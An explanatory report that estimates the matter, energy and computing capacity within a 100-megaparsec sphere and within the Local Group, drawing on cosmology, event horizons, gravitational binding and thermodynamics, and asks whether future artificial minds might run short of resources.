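# Matter, energy and computation in a supercluster, and whether future artificial minds would run short

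## What the question asks and the physics it rests on

A supercluster is a region of space containing many groups and clusters of galaxies. Gravity usually does not hold such a region together, so the expansion of the universe will carry most of its parts away from one another. Researchers who study the very long-term future still often use the supercluster as a unit when they ask how much a technological civilization could ever do. An early example is Nick Bostrom's 2003 estimate of how many lives the local supercluster could support. Later studies have estimated how much matter regions of this size contain, how much energy that matter holds and how much computing the energy could power. These totals are finite but enormous by today's standards, and it is not obvious that anyone would ever run short.

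The question becomes harder when humans share the supply with artificial minds, which run on engineered hardware and could be AI systems or emulated brains (detailed software copies of biological ones). A human body has modest needs, but artificial minds might copy themselves quickly or want unlimited computation. Even a supercluster might then be too small to prevent them from competing with humans.

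Running short can mean having a limited stock, a limited flow or a rival. If the stock is limited, there is a fixed amount of matter and energy, and using some today leaves less for later. If the flow is limited, the rate of use is capped however large the total is. A household with solar panels will not exhaust the Sun, but it cannot draw more power from them at noon than its roof receives. Rivals can fight over shares even when there is enough for everyone, as heirs sometimes do over a large estate. Two civilizations could fight over a galaxy that neither had begun to use up.

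*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) calculates the resources of a supercluster in detail. It treats each civilization as a single actor that has largely solved its internal coordination problems and can keep control of its territory against others. The calculation therefore excludes rivalry, and its totals cover only how much matter and energy is available and how fast it can be used.

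### From a star to a supercluster

A light-year is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.5 trillion kilometres. Astronomers more often use the parsec, which is 3.26 light-years, along with the kiloparsec (kpc, a thousand parsecs) and the megaparsec (Mpc, a million).

| Structure | Width in light-years | Width in parsecs |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.00000015 (4.6 light-seconds) | 0.000000045 |
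| A galaxy the size of the Milky Way | 130,000 | 40 kpc |
| The Local Group | 10 million | 3 Mpc |
| A large galaxy cluster | 20 million | 6 Mpc |
| The Virgo Supercluster | 110 million | 34 Mpc |
| The Laniakea Supercluster | 520 million | 160 Mpc |

The step from star to galaxy is by far the largest. A galaxy is nearly a trillion times wider than a star, while Laniakea is only about fifty times wider than the Local Group, a collection of roughly a hundred galaxies, the two biggest being the Milky Way and Andromeda. Scientific American gives the Local Group's width as about 10 million light-years, but its edge is partly a matter of definition. *Problems of cosmology on small scales of the Universe* (2026) puts the boundary at the "zero-velocity sphere", inside which galaxies fall together and outside which they recede. It finds a radius of about 1 Mpc, or a width of about 6.5 million light-years.

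Superclusters have even looser edges. OpenStax's *The universe on the large scale* places the Local Group in the Virgo Supercluster. *The Laniakea supercluster of galaxies* (2014) drew a larger boundary around all the galaxies whose local motions converge on the same region, and named the result Laniakea. But according to *Cosmography of the Sloan Basin of Attraction and Neighborhood* (2026), the flow from our position has about a 60% chance of ending in Shapley, a different concentration of galaxies, and about a 40% chance of ending in an enlarged Laniakea.

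### Power, energy and the Kardashev scale

Power is the rate at which energy is supplied or used, and one watt of power is one joule of energy per second. A stock of fuel is therefore measured in joules and a flow of starlight in watts, and converting between them requires knowing how long the supply has to last.

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed to rank civilizations by power. His Type I used about 4 × 10¹² W, his figure for humanity at the time. Type II commanded the output of the Sun, 4 × 10²⁶ W, and Type III that of a galaxy of a hundred billion Suns, 4 × 10³⁷ W. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses a later, continuous form:

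$$K = \frac{\log_{10} P - 6}{10}$$

Here P is power in watts. Types I, II and III now fall at exactly 10¹⁶, 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ W, so each whole step in K multiplies power by ten billion. The world's total energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). That is an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ W over the year, which gives K = 0.73.

The scale is logarithmic, so humanity's rating rises slowly as its energy use grows. *Kardashev's Classification at 50+* (2016) put humanity at 0.72 in 2012, and the growth of about 7% in energy use since then has raised that rating by less than 0.01. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) projects that humanity would reach Type I around the year 2500 if energy use kept growing as it has since 1975. The gap to Type II is far larger. In one second the Sun emits as much energy as humanity would use in more than 600,000 years at its 2025 rate.

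K measures how fast a civilization uses energy, not how much it has in reserve. If two civilizations had identical reserves, and one used them up in a year while the other spread them over a trillion years, their K values would differ by 1.2. The civilization with the lower K would have lost only speed. For minds that can wait, a high K is not obviously an advantage.

### Entropy, and why computers give off heat

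Life and machines use up order, not energy. The energy a machine uses still exists afterward. Earth, for example, radiates about as much energy to space as it receives from the Sun, even though sunlight powers nearly everything that lives here.

Entropy measures a system's disorder by counting, on a logarithmic scale, the microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. A gas confined to one corner of a box has fewer possible arrangements, and so lower entropy, than the same gas spread through the whole box. Once the partition is removed, the gas spreads and does not go back. More generally, the second law of thermodynamics holds that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall. Negentropy is the gap between a system's present entropy and the highest it could have. A hot star surrounded by cold space has a lot of negentropy, while a lukewarm gas at one uniform temperature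 may hold just as much energy but has none, so no engine can run on it.

Computing uses up negentropy whenever it discards information. Resetting a memory cell to 0, whether it held 0 or 1, turns two possible states of the cell into one. The basic laws of motion never merge two histories into one, so the difference between them must survive somewhere else. It passes into the random motion of the surroundings as heat. The least heat that one such erasure can release is the Landauer limit, which is smaller when the surroundings are colder. Erasure usually uses energy, but Sandberg and colleagues point out that it could instead use another ordered reservoir, such as a store of aligned particle spins.

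A computer that runs continuously must shed heat as fast as it makes it, and in space it can do so only by radiating from its surface. To radiate more, the surface has to be hotter, and a hotter machine uses more energy to erase each bit. Sandberg and colleagues show that a civilization that uses its energy faster therefore gets less computation from the same total, even when energy is plentiful. At present, the coldest surroundings available almost everywhere are the night sky, which the afterglow of the Big Bang keeps at 2.725 degrees above absolute zero.

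Computing is still a minor use of energy on Earth. Gurses estimates that data centres drew an average of 55 gigawatts of electricity in 2025. Including the fuel used to generate that electricity, they consumed about 0.7% of humanity's energy supply.

### Expansion and the event horizon

Distant galaxies are moving away from ours, and the farther away they are, the faster they recede. *The Expanding Universe* (Davis, 2025) gives the rule as v = HD, where v is the speed of recession, H is the expansion rate and D is the distance. At the present rate of roughly 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec (Mpc), a galaxy 100 Mpc away recedes at about 7,000 kilometres per second. This happens because the space between galaxies is growing, not because they are flying outward through space from a centre, and an observer in any of them would see the same pattern.

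Objects held together by a strong enough force do not expand with the universe. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, compares them to two weights joined by a spring, which stay almost the same distance apart while the rubber sheet beneath them stretches. Atoms, planets, galaxies and whole clusters of galaxies behave this way. A structure is gravitationally bound when its own gravity is strong enough that expansion will never pull it apart. Most superclusters are not bound, and Laniakea falls far short. *On the definition of superclusters* (2015) calculates that its average density is about 0.94 of the cosmic mean, so only some dense patches inside it will collapse while the supercluster as a whole disperses.

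In the late 1990s astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the unknown cause dark energy, and it makes up about 70% of the energy in the universe. The acceleration limits which galaxies a traveller can ever reach. On Ord's figures, distances between unbound galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Imagine a map of today's galaxies that stretches along with space. In each doubling period, a ray of light crosses half as much of the map as it did in the period before. However long the ray travels, these stretches add up to no more than twice the first, so it never gets past a certain point on the map.

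With pure doubling, that point would be 17.3 billion light-years away. For light leaving Earth now, it is 16.5 billion light-years away, because the expansion rate is still above its long-run value. This boundary is the cosmic event horizon. Nothing sent now, not even light, will ever complete the trip between Earth and a place beyond it, in either direction.

Telescopes show galaxies beyond the horizon because their light set out billions of years ago, when they were much closer. Ord calculates that less than 5% of the galaxies visible today lie within reach, even at the speed of light. On average, about three more become unreachable each year. Light can still reach some galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light-years away, even though they recede faster than light, because the expansion also carries the light along once it is on its way. That distance is often mistaken for the boundary.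 In roughly 150 billion years, each bound group will have no other group inside its horizon.

All of this assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density, as in the standard cosmological model. Ord warns that the model is not settled science. If dark energy weakened enough for the universe's expansion to stop accelerating, the horizon would not be a permanent limit, and the supply of matter and energy could be much larger.

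### The estimate in seven steps

Getting from a region of sky to an answer about scarcity takes seven steps, and they rest on very different kinds of evidence.

1. Choose the region. Measured distances and the theory of gravity show which galaxies will stay together. How fast a spacecraft could travel between them is a guess about engineering.
2. Count the matter. This is mostly measurement, although astronomers have to infer the dark matter from its pull on things they can see.
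3. Convert matter to energy. Established theory gives the ceiling, Einstein's E = mc². How close a real machine could come to it is uncertain.
4. Convert energy to computation. Thermodynamics, also well established, gives the minimum cost of erasing a bit.
5. Allow for time. The universe is cooling, and colder surroundings make erasure cheaper. The theory is standard, but it has to hold for a trillion years or more, on hardware that nobody has built.
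6. Convert computation to minds. This needs a figure for how much computing one mind takes, and researchers have only rough estimates.
7. Compare supply with demand. What artificial minds would want, how fast they would multiply and whether they would keep agreements are guesses about behaviour.

The possible errors differ greatly in size. Wempe, White and colleagues (2026) infer in *The mass distribution in and around the Local Group* that the group's two main galaxies, including their dark matter, have a combined mass of 3.3 trillion Suns, give or take 0.6 trillion. Some earlier estimates were as low as 1.3 trillion. Astronomers consider a factor of two or three a large disagreement, but it hardly matters beside step 5, where Sandberg and colleagues argue that waiting could multiply the achievable computation by as much as 10³⁰. Ord treats that gain as an upper bound and notes that others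 have questioned the strategy.

Step 7 has a different kind of uncertainty, which better instruments would not reduce. Sandberg and colleagues assume that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources". If that is right, demand has no natural limit and even the largest supply could fall short. If many goals are satiable, meaning that extra resources beyond some amount add little or nothing, the same supply could be far more than anyone wants.

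The numbers in this report come from two worked cases. Case A is a sphere of 100 Mpc radius filled with matter at the average cosmic density. It is a little larger than Laniakea and does not depend on where astronomers draw the boundaries of superclusters. Davis gives about this radius as the scale above which the universe looks even on average, although a particular sphere of that size can still hold noticeably more or less matter than the mean. Case B is the Local Group, which is far smaller but gravitationally bound, so its matter will still be together after everything else has passed beyond the horizon.

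## Which matter can be reached, and which stays together

How much matter a civilization could control depends first on which matter is counted. The broadest count includes everything its spacecraft could ever reach. A narrower one includes only places that could still send something home, and the narrowest includes only matter that gravity will hold together permanently. The totals range from billions of galaxies for the broadest count to about a hundred for the narrowest.

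| Boundary | Radius in light-years | Galaxies inside |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest that light leaving now can get | 16.5 billion | 20 billion |
| Farthest that a light-speed traveller can go and still return | 8.2 billion | 2 billion |
| Case A (100 Mpc) | 326 million | about 130,000 |
| A large cluster such as Virgo | about 10 million | about 1,000 |
| Case B (the Local Group) | about 3 million | 55 to 100 |

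Most of these figures come from Ord. The galaxy count for case A is its volume multiplied by the average density he uses, 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years. He counts 55 galaxies in the Local Group, but more recent lists are longer because astronomers keep finding faint dwarf galaxies.

### How far a craft could get

The outermost boundary is the event horizon. Ord calls everything inside it the affectable universe and estimates that it holds between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars.

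Only light can approach the edge of this region. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how far solid craft might get. They picture small machines that build copies of themselves from material they find on arrival. A launcher powered by the Sun sends each machine toward its own galaxy, the machine coasts nearly all the way, and an onboard rocket brakes it at the end. The braking fuel limits the speed, which they put at 50% of light speed for nuclear fission, 80% for fusion and 99% for antimatter. The distances below are in gigaparsecs (Gpc), each a thousand megaparsecs.

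| Launch speed | Reach when coasting | Bright galaxies within that reach | Reach at a steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 1.24 Gpc | 116 million | 2.5 Gpc |
| 80% | 2.33 Gpc | 762 million | 4.0 Gpc |
| 99% | 4.09 Gpc | 4.13 billion | 5.0 Gpc |

A coasting craft slows relative to the galaxies it passes because the expansion of space reduces its momentum. The last column applies a rule from Ord: a craft that holds a steady fraction of light speed, either by firing its engines again or by stopping along the way to relaunch, can travel that same fraction of the distance light could. At half of light speed, this doubles the distance the craft can reach and gives it access to about eight times as much matter.

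Durability is a bigger obstacle than energy. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that if each machine weighed 30 grams, a launcher could send one or more to every galaxy in range using at most six hours of the Sun's output, even if it captured only a third of the light. With 500-tonne machines, this would take up to 11,400 years, still far less time than the journey. But at 99% of light speed, a speck of dust weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, so they allow 40 machines per galaxy in the hope that one arrives. Any that arrive must still work after millions or billions of years in space.

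Case A would require much less advanced engineering, since a craft averaging 2% of light speed would eventually reach its edge. A craft leaving from Earth's position would still need to travel at about 0.2% of light speed or faster to escape the Milky Way.

The reachable region shrinks while a civilization waits, but slowly. Ord puts the loss at about one part in 5 billion per year.

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
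|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

These proportions are nearly the same for any speed above 2% of light speed. A year's delay puts three galaxies out of reach, but Ord argues that it would be worthwhile if it made the craft faster, or the launch more likely to succeed, by just one part in 5 billion. By this reasoning, a civilization with no rivals could prepare for millions of years and lose almost nothing. The deadline for leaving the Local Group is about 150 billion years away for craft travelling at light speed, and about 80 billion years away for craft travelling at 2% of it.

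### What stays in contact

Settlers can arrive somewhere and find that no message from them will ever get home. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, treats the distance light can still cover, which he puts at 16.6 billion light-years, as a budget. The outward trip spends part of it. Each message spends more, because the horizon keeps closing in while the message travels. If v is the craft's speed as a fraction of light speed, and n is the number of messages that the colony and home can send in turn, the farthest possible colony is at a distance of

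$$R_n = \frac{v\,R_{max}}{1 + v\,n}$$

where R_max is the whole budget. Distances here are on the map of today's galaxies, which stretches along with space. With n = 0 the formula gives the farthest place the craft can get to. With n = 1 it gives the farthest place from which a new colony can send home a single message.

For a civilization that expands at almost the speed of light, the one-message limit is half as far out as the final frontier, so seven-eighths of the territory lies beyond it. At 26% of light speed, half the territory does. Faster expansion therefore cuts off a larger fraction of the territory, but it also increases the radius of the region that stays in touch from 3.4 billion to 8.3 billion light-years.

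Much nearer galaxies could exchange more messages with the Milky Way, but the number is still finite. Olson takes NGC 300, 6 million light-years away, as the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group, and finds that it could exchange about 2,770 messages with the Milky Way before the expansion of the universe ended contact. For the Perseus–Pisces Supercluster, 230 million light-years away, the number is about 70. For a colony at the edge of case A, founded by craft travelling at half the speed of light, the same formula gives about 49. The earliest of those messages would each take more than 300 million years to arrive.

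Whether this matters depends on what the civilization wants. Olson points out that if it cared only about its home region, colonies beyond the one-message limit would be worthless to it, since they could never send back materials or even the result of a calculation. Expansion should then stop at the limit. If each colony instead valued its own growth, expansion would continue, even if the colonies' goals diverged. Settlements would still use the matter in a region like case A, but they would gradually lose the ability to share it.

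### What gravity will hold

No such limit applies inside a gravitationally bound structure. To find out what is bound, Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, model a small object near a large mass M. The object starts at a distance r₀ and moves outward with the general expansion at speed H₀r₀, where H₀ is the present expansion rate. As it gets farther away, the inward pull of gravity weakens and the outward push of dark energy strengthens. At some distance the two balance. If the object is still moving outward when it reaches that distance, it will never fall back, so it is not bound to the mass.

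So the object is bound only if it comes to a stop before that point. Busha and colleagues write down its energy, set its speed to zero and ask when the resulting equation has a solution. The answer is

$$2GM \geq 5.3\,H_0^2\,r_0^3$$

where G is the gravitational constant. For an expansion rate of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec, this becomes

$$\frac{M}{10^{12}\ \text{Suns}} > 3\left(\frac{r_0}{1\ \text{Mpc}}\right)^3$$

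The mass needed to hold an object grows with the cube of its distance, so holding one twice as far away takes eight times the mass. A lone star of half the Sun's mass can hold objects out to 55 parsecs, and the Milky Way alone can hold them out to about 0.7 Mpc.

| What has to hold together | Mass available (10¹² Suns) | Distance (Mpc) | Mass needed (10¹² Suns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Milky Way and Andromeda | 3.3 | 0.78 | 1.4 |
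| The Local Group out to its edge | 3.3 | 1 | 3 |
| The Virgo Cluster and the Local Group | 700 | 16 | 12,000 |
| The Virgo Supercluster | 1,500 | 17 | 15,000 |
| Case A | 170,000 | 100 | 3,000,000 |

The Local Group passes the test, but only narrowly at its edge. If its radius is 1.5 Mpc, as the larger of the published widths implies, the outermost dwarf galaxies fail. Losing them would hardly change the supply of matter, because nearly all the mass is in the Milky Way and Andromeda, which pass easily and are already falling toward each other.

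The Virgo Cluster is the nearest large cluster, but its mass is too small to keep our galaxy bound to it. Busha and colleagues took that mass to be at most 10¹⁴ Suns and found it about 100 times too small. The table uses a newer, higher estimate of about 7 × 10¹⁴ Suns, which Kashibadze, Karachentsev and Karachentseva derived in 2020 from the motions of galaxies around the cluster. This is still about 18 times too small. The cluster itself will stay together, because this mass can hold everything within about 6 Mpc of its centre.

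Astronomers commonly put the mass of the whole Virgo Supercluster at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ Suns. Even if all of that mass were at the centre, it would bind only matter within 8 Mpc of it, less than half the distance to the edge. Nine-tenths of the supercluster's volume lies outside that radius.

Busha and colleagues assume that the object is now moving with the general expansion, but gravity has been slowing nearby galaxies for billions of years. Dünner, Araya and colleagues (2005), in *The Limits of Bound Structures in the Accelerating Universe*, include that slowing and get a more lenient test, with 1.18 in place of 3, which makes each bound radius about a third larger. In their simulations of the far future, the sphere set by this test enclosed 99.7% of the matter that stayed bound, but about 28% of the matter inside it escaped. They conclude that the stricter test gives the better estimate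 of bound mass. Both tests lead to the same conclusions here. Under the lenient one, the Virgo Supercluster binds its inner 11 Mpc, and the Local Group is still far outside that radius.

Because mass and volume both grow as the cube of the radius, each test amounts to a minimum density. A region's matter must be about 18 times as dense as the cosmic average to pass the strict test, or about 8 times to pass the lenient one. Laniakea, at 0.94 times the average, is far below both thresholds. Case A has exactly the average density, so it falls short of the strict threshold by a factor of about 18, whatever its size.

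Some superclusters have bound cores. Reisenegger and colleagues found in 2000 that the centre of the Shapley concentration is already collapsing out to a radius of at least 11 Mpc, a region that contains 11 catalogued clusters. Dünner and colleagues would reserve the word "supercluster" for structures like this, the largest that gravity will keep together, and *Future Evolution of Bound Superclusters in an Accelerating Universe* (2008) uses the same definition. Laniakea would not be a supercluster under that definition, though the word is more commonly used in a looser sense.

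Matter has almost finished separating into groups that gravity will hold together. In *Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*, Nagamine and Loeb simulated our neighbourhood and found that bound objects stop gaining matter within about 30 billion years. The Milky Way and Andromeda eventually merge into the only massive galaxy left inside our horizon.

### Gathering matter before it recedes

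A civilization that wanted one large, permanent store would have to move matter against the expansion. Sandberg and colleagues estimate how much it could collect. To come home, matter at a distance r has to overcome a recession speed of about H₀r. They assume the best rocket that physics allows, which turns mass entirely into energy and expels it at the speed of light. After a change of speed v, the fraction of the original mass that remains is

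$$\frac{m_1}{m_0} = \sqrt{\frac{c - v}{c + v}}$$

where c is the speed of light. Galaxies 100 Mpc away recede at about 2% of light speed, so 98% of their mass would survive the trip. At 1 Gpc the figure is 79%, and at 3 Gpc about 42%.

Adding up every shell of space from the edge of a supercluster to the distance where recession reaches the speed of light gives an estimated total of more than 12,000 times the supercluster's own mass. But someone has to travel to that matter first, and the galaxies recede further during the trip. If the outward trip is made at light speed, the farthest matter worth sending back is 2.52 Gpc away today. The total then drops to 2,705 times the supercluster's mass, and only 7.7% of the reachable mass remains.

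This is an upper limit, partly because it assumes that all the mass can be used as fuel, including dark matter, which nobody knows how to burn or even handle. If neither dark matter nor diffuse gas can power the move, Sandberg and colleagues say, the yield falls by a factor of about a hundred. That leaves roughly 27 times the supercluster's mass, before counting the energy needed to climb out of each cluster's gravity. The estimate also leaves out the energy needed to brake on arrival and the extra speed required because the universe's expansion is accelerating.

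Their supercluster is also unusual. It has a radius of 50 Mpc and is 20 times as dense as its surroundings, which is just enough to make it gravitationally bound. Nothing that large near us is close to that dense, so the multiplier does not apply to Virgo or Laniakea. On their figure for the density of matter, the total collected would be about 10²¹ solar masses. That much mass within a radius of less than about 90 Mpc would be a black hole, so the supercluster meant to receive it is too small to hold it.

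The physicist Dan Hooper proposed a less extreme method in *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018). A civilization would surround stars with Dyson swarms, clouds of collectors that capture most of a star's light, and use the energy to push each star toward home. He finds that this works best for stars of 0.2 to 1 solar mass, because heavier stars burn out on the way and lighter ones give too little power to be moved in time. The civilization could gather stars from as far as several tens of megaparsecs away, which might multiply its available energy by several thousand. Sandberg and colleagues obtained a similar factor, but Hooper's baseline is the Local Group, which is far smaller than their supercluster.

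Moving the civilization may be easier than moving the matter. In a 2018 essay, *Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future*, the astronomer Avi Loeb suggested relocating to a rich cluster, where gravity has already gathered the matter. The Virgo cluster has about 200 times the mass of the Local Group's two main galaxies, and spacecraft travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach it in a little over 500 million years. Ord likewise uses the largest existing cluster a civilization could reach as the lower bound on what it could secure in one place. His upper bound is the roughly 2 billion galaxies close enough to reach and return from, although any real method of collecting them would waste much of their matter.

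Case B is therefore a low figure even for a civilization that insists on staying together. A cluster would give it hundreds of times more matter, and it would not have to move any galaxies. The matter in case A is easy to reach, but most of it is useful only to a civilization willing to live in separate pieces.

### If dark energy changes

Most writing on the far future, like the figures above, treats dark energy as constant. *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) does too, but says new cosmology could dramatically change its timeline for settlement. Ord classifies the alternatives by w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density.

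| Value of w | What expansion does | What happens to the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Speeds up until it tears apart even atoms, the "Big Rip" | Time itself may end |
| −1 (constant dark energy) | Approaches steady doubling | Stays as described above |
| Between −1 and −1/3 | Keeps accelerating, but more gently | Still allows only a finite number of reachable galaxies |
| Between −1/3 and 0 | Stops accelerating | Disappears |

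When Ord wrote in 2021, measurements put w within about 10% of −1. The case for constant dark energy has since weakened. In March 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) team, which maps galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, published results based on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow, the results fit a changing dark energy better than a constant one, at 3.1 sigma. If dark energy were constant, a mismatch that large would occur by chance about once in 500 tries. Adding data on exploding stars, which serve as distance markers, gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue.

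Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they claim a discovery. The differences between catalogues also suggest that errors in the supernova data could account for part of the signal. Later in 2025 the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated its supernovae, which reduced the evidence from 4.2 to 3.2 sigma. The result is still worth taking seriously, but it is too weak to justify replacing the standard model.

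In the fits that DESI favours, dark energy is weakening today. If the same formula held in the future, w would soon rise above −1/3, which would end the acceleration and remove the horizon. But the formula describes the past, and dark energy could instead level off at a lower density, which would leave a more distant horizon.

Even in a universe without a horizon, resources could be limited. Ord notes that many physicists expect most matter to decay eventually, so travellers who arrived late enough would find only scattered particles, perhaps worth less than the energy it took to collect them. They would also be likely to meet other civilizations expanding in the opposite direction. How dark energy behaves matters much less for the Local Group, which stays bound if dark energy is constant or weakens. Only a Big Rip would pull it apart.

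## How much matter there is and how much energy it yields

Case A, the sphere of 100 Mpc radius at average cosmic density, contains about 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ kg of matter, or 1.7 × 10¹⁷ times the mass of the Sun. Sandberg and colleagues break that total down by the form the matter takes. The last column gives each item's share of ordinary matter, which is made of atoms.

| Component | Mass in case A (kg) | Share of ordinary matter |
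|---|---|---|
| Planets and other condensed matter | 3.9 × 10⁴² | 0.008% |
| Stars, including burnt-out and failed ones | 2.7 × 10⁴⁵ | 5.4% |
| Black holes | 8 × 10⁴³ | 0.16% |
| Interstellar gas | 8.7 × 10⁴⁴ | 1.7% |
| Intergalactic gas | 4.7 × 10⁴⁶ | 93% |
| All ordinary matter | 5.0 × 10⁴⁶ | 100% |
| Dark matter | 2.8 × 10⁴⁷ | |
| Total | 3.3 × 10⁴⁷ | |

Dark matter makes up 85% of the total. Stars and the gas between them, which are nearly everything visible in a photograph of a galaxy, make up about 1%.

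Sandberg and colleagues label these figures as the contents of a supercluster, but they describe a sphere of average density. The same table lists the matter within 1.24, 2.33 and 4.09 Gpc, the distances that coasting craft could reach at three launch speeds, and every entry grows in proportion to volume. For the 1.24 Gpc column, the ratio of volumes and the ratio of total masses are

$$\left(\frac{1.24}{0.1}\right)^3 = 1{,}907 \qquad \frac{6.31\times10^{50}}{3.31\times10^{47}} = 1{,}906$$

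So the whole table is based on a single density, 2.7 × 10⁻²⁷ kg per cubic metre, which equals the cosmic mean. The figures therefore suit case A exactly. A gravitationally bound supercluster would need to be about 18 times as dense, so one of the same size would hold far more matter.

### Where the ordinary matter is

The breakdown is based on a census that Fukugita and Peebles published in 2004. According to *Cosmology with Fast Radio Bursts* (2024), they could assign only 6–7% of ordinary matter to stars and 4–5% to the hot gas in massive galaxy clusters. Measurements of the early universe showed how much ordinary matter there should be, but astronomers had not directly detected most of the other 90%. Later surveys found much of it, though *Statistical properties and cosmological applications of fast radio bursts* (2024) still puts the missing part at about 30%.

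Measurements of fast radio bursts have largely closed the gap. These bursts are flashes of radio waves from other galaxies, most lasting a few thousandths of a second. Free electrons in space slow low frequencies more than high ones, so the low frequencies arrive later, and astronomers can use the delay to work out how many electrons the flash passed. Nearly all the gas between galaxies is ionized, meaning its atoms have lost electrons, so counting the electrons gives a count of the atoms.

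*A gas-rich cosmic web revealed by the partitioning of the missing baryons* (Connor, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) combines 39 bursts located by a radio array in California with 30 from earlier work. It uses them to distinguish the gas inside haloes (the clouds of dark matter that surround galaxies, groups and clusters) from the gas outside them.

| Location | Share of ordinary matter |
|---|---|
| Gas outside all haloes | 76% (65% to 86%) |
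| Thin gas inside haloes | 15% (5% to 26%) |
| Stars and their remnants | 4% to 7% |
| Cold gas in galaxies | about 1% |

The first row is based on the delays of distant bursts. Every burst beyond a certain distance showed at least a minimum delay that grew with distance, which means that gas fills the space between haloes too. If most of the gas sat in haloes, most bursts would miss it and arrive with only a small delay. The split between gas inside and outside haloes depends on a single computer simulation of the universe, and Connor and colleagues widened their error bars by 30% to allow for that. A separate method that doesn't need the split put all the thin ionized gas at 94%, give or take 5%. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining the Baryon Fraction in Extragalactic Diffuse Ionized Gas*, used 124 bursts and also found more than 90%.

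The share in stars is harder to measure because most stellar mass is in small, faint stars. Estimates go as high as 14%, depending on how many of these stars astronomers assume. Connor and colleagues used the bursts to set an upper limit of 9%. The 5.4% in the case A inventory is well below that limit, so the newer census does not change the masses. It does show that some of the inventory's "intergalactic" gas lies inside haloes, where gravity has already begun to collect it.

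The gas outside haloes is light because the Big Bang produced almost nothing except hydrogen and helium, in a ratio of about three to one by mass, and only stars have made heavier elements in quantity since. It is thin because, although gravity pulled some of the gas into galaxies, exploding stars and outflows from giant black holes blew much of it back out or kept it from falling in. Connor and colleagues cite a simulation in which about 60% of ordinary matter ended up outside haloes with these processes switched off, and more than 85% with the black holes' outflows switched on.

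If the intergalactic gas in case A were spread evenly, a kilogram of it would fill nearly twice the volume of the Sun. A scoop with an opening of one square kilometre, moving through the gas at 1,000 kilometres per second, would need about 80 million years to collect one kilogram. Fusing the hydrogen as it came in would yield about 0.18 watts. Moving the gas would be much easier than collecting it. Gas at the edge of case A recedes at about 7,000 kilometres per second, and stopping it would take about 5% of the energy that fusing its hydrogen would release.

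### The Local Group

Recent estimates of the Local Group's mass, the starting point for case B, range from about 2.5 to 5 trillion Suns. The oldest method, the timing argument, assumes that the Milky Way and Andromeda started out together at the Big Bang, moved apart and are now falling back toward each other. It calculates the mass needed to turn them around in the time available. With a separation of 780 kpc, a closing speed of 109 kilometres per second and an age of 13.8 billion years, the simplest version gives about 4.3 trillion Suns. *Timing Mass of the Local Group* (Strigari 2025) includes Andromeda's sideways motion and the push of dark energy, which together raise the figure to about 5 trillion.

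Strigari adds that the timing argument tends to give more mass than other methods. Earlier collisions between galaxies may have altered the speeds it uses. *Impact of merger histories on the timing argument estimate* (2025) puts the true mass at 0.85 times the timing mass, but with an uncertainty range of 0.48 to 1.5, which covers all the other estimates.

Makarov, Makarov and colleagues (2025), in *The frozen outskirts*, look instead at 11 dwarf galaxies on the group's outskirts. A heavier group would slow their outward motion more. Seven of the 11 agree closely and imply a mass of 2.47 trillion Suns, with a stated error of 6%. That method treats the surrounding matter as a sphere, but Wempe and colleagues find that most of this matter lies in a flat sheet extending at least 10 Mpc from us. The outer parts of the sheet pull the dwarfs outward, so assuming a sphere leads to too low an estimate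 of the mass in and around the group. Case B uses Wempe and colleagues' figure of 3.3 trillion Suns, which allows for the sheet.

The Local Group has more of its mass in stars, and less in gas, than the cosmic proportions would predict. Astronomers commonly put the Milky Way's stars at about 60 billion solar masses and Andromeda's at about 100 billion. Together, that is six times what the proportions in case A would predict for a group of this mass. Connor and colleagues find that haloes of this size and smaller hold about 35% (uncertainty range 10% to 65%) of the gas they would have if ordinary matter followed dark matter.

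| Component | Mass in case B (kg) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Planets and other condensed matter | 5 × 10³⁸ | Same ratio to stars as in case A |
| Stars | 3.2 × 10⁴¹ | 160 billion Suns |
| Black holes | 1 × 10⁴⁰ | Same ratio to stars as in case A |
| Cold gas in galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁰ | About 20 billion Suns |
| Thin gas in haloes | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ | 35% of the cosmic share |
| All ordinary matter | 7.2 × 10⁴¹ | Sum of the above |
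| Dark matter | 5.8 × 10⁴² | Total minus ordinary matter |
| Total | 6.6 × 10⁴² | 3.3 trillion Suns |

Case A has about 50,000 times as much matter as case B, but only about 8,600 times as much in stars. Stars and cold gas make up half of the ordinary matter in case B, compared with 7% in case A. A civilization that stayed in the Local Group would have less matter to use, but a much larger share of it would be dense and accessible.

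### Material for machines

Computers, collectors and spacecraft must be built from solids, which require elements heavier than helium. In case A, planets and other condensed matter account for one part in 13,000 of the ordinary matter. Fusing all the ordinary matter would release about 8 × 10¹⁸ joules for each kilogram of those solids. A one-kilogram machine running at a kilowatt would take 260 million years to use up its share. A civilization that wanted to use its energy quickly would therefore run short of solids for building machines long before it ran out of energy.

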